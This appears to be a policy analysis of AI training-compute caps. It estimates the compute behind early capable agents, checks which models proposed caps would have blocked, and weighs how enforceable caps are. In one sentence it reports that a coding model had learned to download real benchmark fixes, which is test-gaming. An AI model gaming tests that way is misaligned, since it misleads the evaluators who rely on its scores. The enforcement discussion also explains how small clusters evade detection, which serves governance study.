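The counting rule matters most for small models. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next partly on the output of a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, which rewrote web pages, composed questions and answers, and generated examples of agents at work. The rewritten pages alone raised the score on one coding test from 54.4% to 63.1%. The larger model uses 35 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 15 trillion tokens too, its training took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Aguirre's rule would add all of that to Qwen3-Coder-Next's total.

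If teachers are counted, a different model might have crossed 70% with the least training compute. In the Qwen Team's own tests, MiniMax-M2.1 scored between 70.4% and 74.8% with three scaffolds. If MiniMax used no larger teacher, M2.1 would qualify at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting teachers might therefore shrink the gap between the first and lowest crossings at the 50% threshold from around a hundredfold to ten- to twentyfold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure is the same whether or not teachers are counted.

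### How much compute a longer task takes

Time horizons are the only milestone for which researchers have proposed a formula linking strictness to compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that an agent's horizon depends on its "effective" compute, which is its training compute C multiplied by a number A that represents the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that achieves the same result with half the compute doubles A.

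From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and the compute behind AI research grew at steady exponential rates. In the authors' model, that implies a fixed relation between the horizon Y and effective compute:

log Y = constant + γ (log A + log C)

The number γ (gamma) measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Doubling the horizon would take twice the effective compute at γ = 1 and four times as much at γ = 0.5.

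Suppose two models share the same algorithms but differ in size. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant and A, and leaves

log (Y₂ / Y₁) = γ log (C₂ / C₁)

A horizon k times as long therefore needs k^(1/γ) times the training compute.

Past growth rates give a value for γ. A doubling every 7 months means that horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year. An Epoch AI estimate that Whitfill and colleagues cite has the training compute of frontier models growing 4- to 5-fold a year, say 4.5. They put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute then grew 4.5 × 3.5, or about 16-fold, and

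γ = log 3.3 / log 15.75 ≈ 0.43

With that value, each doubling of the horizon takes about five times the compute. Going from one hour to eight is three doublings, so it takes about 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as much compute.

The formula also implies that a 2.3-fold systematic error in METR's human timings, the size ErnestScribbler considered, is equivalent to about a sevenfold error in compute. If the limit were set at a tenth of the compute of a model with a one-hour horizon, as a safety margin, the corresponding horizon would be about 22 minutes.

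Whitfill and colleagues tested the relation on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so plotting log horizon against log compute should give a straight line. They inferred horizons for Qwen from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A common slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation in horizon within the groups, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

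The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, leaving the largest with relatively little data for its size. Adjusting for this improved the fit to 94.9%. The slope was about 0.454, so going from one hour to eight would take just under 100 times the compute.

This is decent support for the general shape, but the paper doesn't treat it as decisive. It covers only two families, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. If γ falls as models grow, long horizons require even more compute than the formula implies.

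The estimate from growth rates also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Across that range, the same calculation gives 45 to nearly 8,000 times the compute for the step from one hour to eight.

### What frontier models actually used

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour with about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If an eight-hour model needed 125 times as much, it would have taken 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times the largest published estimate for any training run. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours only a year later.

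Anthropic hasn't disclosed Opus 4.6's compute, so Opus 4.5 is a better test of the formula. METR measured its time horizon at 320 minutes, 5.3 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the formula, that increase should have taken about 50 times the compute if algorithms hadn't improved. The informal guess is that Opus 4.5 used only 6 to 15 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Better algorithms would have to account for the remaining factor of 3 to 8 in nine months. At a rate of 3.5-fold a year, they would account for a factor of 2.6, so the formula is slightly off but not absurd.

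The formula does worse over the previous two years. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while training compute rose only about 1.6-fold. The formula would require roughly 700 times the effective compute for that rise. Algorithms would have to supply almost all of it by improving more than 20-fold a year, which is inside the authors' interval but far from their central estimate.

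"Algorithms" here has to include post-training, because it can lengthen horizons a great deal while adding little to a model's total compute. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning.

MiniMax's results suggest how much post-training can add. In an experiment comparing designs for M2, a model of the same size scored 54.7% on SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. M2.5 scored 80.2% after extensive reinforcement learning. The test conditions and some of the training probably differed, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes most of M2's practical ability to post-training. Scores thus rose from just above the 50% threshold to just above the 80% one with no change in model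 size. Leading closed models made the same step between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.5.

Larger models still tend to do better when other things are equal, though the effect can be hard to see. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on the same day, and Epoch AI estimates that Opus used three times as much compute. The formula predicts that Opus's horizon would be 1.6 times as long as Sonnet's. On METR's first set of tasks, it was 1.15 times as long, at 86 minutes to Sonnet's 75. The compute estimates are speculative and both horizons have wide error bars, so this doesn't refute the formula.

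The 125-fold figure assumes that algorithms don't improve, so capping training compute at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level would keep agents well short of an eight-hour horizon only if research on algorithms and post-training also stopped.

The eight-hour threshold itself is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

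### Inference compute and scaffolds

Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to do a task. The formula has no separate term for it, so A has to include its effect, along with that of the scaffold. An agent that thinks for longer or makes several attempts can reach a milestone with less training. If the guess for Opus 4.5 is right, the parallel attempts that took Claude Sonnet 4 past 80% on SWE-bench Verified had the same effect as using 4 to 10 times as much training compute.

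Small models gain from a second attempt too. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Qwen3.6 27B solved 76.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 80.5% when at least one of two attempts had to succeed. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.5 27B went from 47.4% to 66.1%. These gains are upper limits, because in real use somebody has to work out which attempt succeeded. Tests can do that for some software, but checking a report or a design may take a person as long as producing it.

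Reasoning models show the effect most clearly. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the first listed model to pass eight hours is OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, at 8.4 hours. Because o4-mini is small, Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Claude 3 Opus, which passed one hour on the same tasks, took about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold from one hour to eight therefore probably lowers the calibration point, although the formula predicts that it would rise if algorithms stayed fixed. Training methods also improved in the thirteen months between the two models, so inference compute doesn't explain the whole difference.

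In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training*, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can sample many answers or reason at length. But inference adds a cost to every task, whereas developers pay for training only once. An agent that needs a hundred attempts may therefore pass a benchmark and still be too expensive to be useful.

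Scaffolds can shift results about as much. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 38.7% and 42.7% of SWE-bench Pro with the two scaffolds that the Qwen Team used. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports 57.8% for the same model, which would put it above a 50% threshold instead of below it. Some of the difference may come from precautions against cheating. The model had learned during training to download the real fixes, and the Qwen Team blocked agents from doing so.

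METR found a smaller effect when it changed its testing software and kept the tasks the same. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. By the formula, that difference corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in training compute.

A model may also be unfamiliar with a scaffold, which can make a capable model appear to miss a milestone. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* tested whether models could write commands in the formats that five coding tools expect. GPT-5.2 got 84% right in one format and 14% in another. Developers can fix this unfamiliarity with a little extra training.

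Fixed test conditions would make the calibration point reproducible, but people who later use a model trained under the cap wouldn't have to follow them. They could give the model a better scaffold and run it for as long as they could afford.

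## What the proposed caps would have allowed

Four groups have each proposed a strict numerical cap on training compute: MIRI, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre, and Andrea Miotti and co-authors in *A Narrow Path*. None of them based its number on when agents became useful, but the compute estimates for early agents still let us check which models each cap would have stopped.

| Proposal | Strict cap (FLOP) | Licensing, registration or monitoring from (FLOP) | Stated reason or aim |
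|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24, and 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | Prevent superintelligence, with a wide margin for ignorance |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | Regulatory proposals often cite the figure |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | More than anyone had used at the time |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Prevent superintelligence for 20 years |

### Where the numbers came from

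MIRI gives the fullest explanation of its cap. It wants people to have the most advanced AI they can without a substantially higher risk of catastrophe, and above all it wants to prevent anyone from training a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, and MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the sensible thing is to brake. It also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, so it set the cap well below the frontier. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars.

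MIRI expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP would by then be enough to train a model that would have required 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI was writing. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B each took about that much to train. Even the strictest of the four caps would therefore probably allow new models as good as those.

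*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, explains in a footnote that it set the cap at 10^27 FLOP because that was more than anyone had used to train an AI system. The essay's *Appendixes* propose separate rules for capable agents. They sort models into tiers, and a developer would need government approval of a safety plan before training a model that was strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. But models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the cap would escape the strictest liability. If that threshold were 10^26 FLOP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would qualify for this exemption.

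Miotti once favoured a much lower cap than the one in *A Narrow Path*. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti helped to write, recommended a moratorium on training above 10^24 FLOP. It noted that AI already matched or beat people at various intellectual tasks, and that the vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10^24 FLOP. Capable agents didn't exist yet, though GPT-4 had already been trained with about twenty times as much compute as the cap allowed. MIRI later chose the same number, but by then it was a looser limit. If training became three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP could achieve about as much in November 2025 as 10^25 FLOP could in October 2023.

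Al Ramiah and colleagues don't derive a number of their own. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a common figure in regulatory proposals, and Koopmanschap and Barten list it as their strict cap. (Koopmanschap is an author of both papers.)

The existing legal thresholds at these levels would not have banned a model for its compute alone. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to decide which developers have extra duties. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a vetoed California bill that combined 10^26 FLOP with a minimum training cost. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter, which can be crude because a developer flagged by mistake faces only some extra scrutiny. A cap set too low would deprive people of the model, so a number that works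 as a filter may be a poor cap.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts thresholds by their distance from the frontier. It places 10^26 FLOP above the frontier, where new abilities are hard to predict, and 10^25 at the frontier, where models may already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but might burden harmless projects. Such labels go out of date quickly. When the paper came out in March 2025, 10^26 was already no longer above the frontier, because xAI had released Grok-3, trained with more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the month before.

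### Which early agents each cap would have stopped

The table includes 10^26 FLOP for comparison, although none of the four groups proposed it. A question mark means the result would change if the compute estimate were wrong by a factor of three.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 × 10^24 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
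| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Blocked | Allowed? | Allowed | Allowed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed? | Allowed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed? | Allowed |
| GPT-5 | Perhaps 5 × 10^25 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed? | Allowed |
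| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked? | Allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Perhaps 2 to 5 × 10^26 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked? | Allowed? |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed? |

Three models have no question mark even though a threefold error in their compute estimates would just move them across a line. DeepSeek published enough detail about R1 to rule out an error that large. Anthropic's statements about cost and compute put the two older Claude models below 10^26, but they are also consistent with a figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely above 10^25.

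A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have stopped none of these models. The limits on processing speed in the same two proposals wouldn't have made much difference either. Aguirre's limit is 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, which is far more than an agent needs. The closed models would still have needed a licence or registration under both proposals.

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have stopped only the largest models. Claude Opus 4 could be above or below the cap. The first models to pass 50% on SWE-bench Verified and reach a one-hour time horizon would have been allowed.

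A cap of 10^25 would have blocked the closed models and allowed the two open-weight ones. That cutoff is awkward because it would have allowed R1 but blocked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the two had similar general ability, as measured by Epoch AI's general index. R1 may have been a much worse agent, however. Only a cap of 10^24 would have blocked every model in the table.

Stopping the first agents might not have delayed later ones for long. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 70% on SWE-bench Verified in May 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 70% in December and was trained with little more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have delayed this milestone by about seven months. Qwen3-Coder-Next, trained with 3 to 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, had passed 70% by March 2026, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have delayed it by about ten months.

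The real delays would probably have been longer, because developers of small models learn from large ones. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next partly on the output of a model that a 10^24 cap would have banned. Because the run used more than 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's proposal would also have required inspectors to approve it and check that it used only techniques on an approved list. Those extra controls matter a lot, because with the cap alone, developers could have caught up in under a year, at least on this benchmark.

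*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* lists four ways to make a model more capable while using less training compute: extensive fine-tuning, reusing an older model (for instance by distillation), expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. The paper is about legal duties, but the same methods would help a developer stay under a cap.

### Models that already exist

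If governments had adopted the *Taking control* cap in October 2023, nobody could legally have trained any model in the table. Those models and much better ones are already in use, so adopting the same cap now would be too late to prevent their training.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people keep using any model from before the treaty, however much compute its training took, and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP. If the treaty took effect in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would remain available.

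The draft cites arms treaties as precedents for a limit below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to each phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The comparison is imperfect because those countries had to give up weapons they already had, whereas MIRI would only stop people from making more large models.

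That fits MIRI's aim, because MIRI doesn't consider the existing models dangerous in the relevant sense. But it doesn't fit the aim of having Tool AI without capable agents, because the existing agents would remain. A government with that aim would also have to withdraw them. It could order a company to switch off a closed model, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

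Post-training has a separate limit because further training can greatly improve an old model. By the usual formula, the limit of 10^23 FLOP would have allowed training DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion more tokens, or 3% of the original amount. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 took about six times the limit, so it would have been illegal. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10^23 FLOP, roughly the maximum allowed.

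Under MIRI's definitions, any further training of a pre-treaty model counts as post-training, so a developer couldn't resume pre-training an old model and claim the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP. But the limit applies to each run, so a series of smaller runs could add up to more than the limit. Inspectors would have to prevent that by refusing approval, which every run above 10^22 FLOP needs.

A developer could also use the outputs of a strong 2026 model to train a small one within the cap, much as Alibaba did. A cap set after agents existed therefore has to be lower than one set before, or come with a rule about using existing models to train new ones, to have the same effect.

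### What the cap should be calibrated to

An advantage of using useful agency as the reference point is that it has already happened, so researchers can test the models and debate estimates of their training compute. Outsiders can also check regulators' reasons for choosing a particular cap. By contrast, a cap set above the largest training run so far would have been about 10^26 FLOP in 2023, and would rise every time someone trained a larger model.

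There is also a safety argument for a cap based on useful agency. An agent that can program for hours without help can also assist with AI research. MIRI worries that if the ability to do such research became widespread, governments would find it harder to check compliance with restrictions on it. Such a cap would apply some way before that point, if the two milestones are far enough apart.

MIRI itself warns, though, that too low a cap would waste a huge amount of value. With a tenfold margin below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cap would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would ban many new models with no known faults simply because they took more compute than that to train.

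How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. MIRI describes an alternative aim, keeping AI from advancing beyond its present level at all, and suggests that someone worried about job losses might hold it. Useful agency is close to what that person cares about. For someone worried only about superintelligence, useful agency is a proxy for superintelligence, and the right cap depends mostly on a guess about how far apart they are.

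Calibrating a cap to dangerous capabilities would avoid that guess. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* outlines how a developer might do this by choosing test scores that are conservative signs of risk, then using scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, to forecast how much training would take its models past those scores. This seems reasonable for one company that knows its own methods.

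Forecasting is much harder for the whole field. As MIRI points out, the standard scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, and someone then has to work out what that means for its real abilities. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. If a treaty froze both, the forecasts might become reliable, and regulators could then raise or lower the cap with some confidence.

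The third option is to regulate capability instead of compute, since more compute doesn't always make a better agent, as GPT-4.5 showed. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, from Miotti's organisation ControlAI, makes a related argument against banning new data centres in the United States. It argues that policies that don't target superintelligence directly will fail, and recommends a global prohibition on superintelligence instead.

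But a prohibition still needs a way to tell beforehand which training runs would break it. Developers know a run's compute in advance but not what the model will be able to do, so they might cross a capability limit by accident. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody has thought of. These are good reasons to keep a compute limit even if regulators also test models.

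 a compute limit in place, even if regulators test models as well.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad capability tests to update the cap. Suppose regulators had started with 10^25 FLOP in May 2025 and lowered it in proportion to the least compute known to reach 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The cap would have fallen to about 6 × 10^23 when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December, and to between 6 and 9 × 10^22 by March 2026 because of Qwen3-Coder-Next. The second cut wouldn't have happened if regulators had counted the compute of Qwen3-Coder-Next's teacher model. With a broader set of tests, the cap would probably have fallen more slowly, but it would still have fallen.

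### How low a cap can go

Inspectors must be able to find people who break the cap, which gets harder as the cap falls. The table shows how many H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could reach each cap in about ten months. The descriptions draw on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100 chips needed | Power | How the site looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container, with ordinary air conditioning |
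| 10^25 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for the size of the building |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal |

Satellite images can reliably reveal sites of 10 MW or more. That figure comes from one analysis, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records don't help much with small sites either, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips. Intelligence agencies may do better than published research suggests. But these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined country might be able to conceal 10,000 chips or more.

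On this evidence, inspectors who relied on finding buildings could enforce a cap of about 10^26 FLOP, which is too high to have stopped the first useful agents. To enforce a lower cap, they would need to know where nearly all the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If those were comparable to H100s, they would be enough for 10,000 clusters of 100.

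MIRI would require monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed, or about five years at 40% of that speed. The monitoring threshold therefore protects the main cap fairly well against anyone with a single small cluster, though MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

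The post-training limit is less secure. The same 16 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at full speed, or in six months at 40% of that speed, if the model was small enough to train on them. If more efficient training forced governments to lower the main cap to 10^23 as well, people could break that cap with hardware the treaty doesn't monitor.
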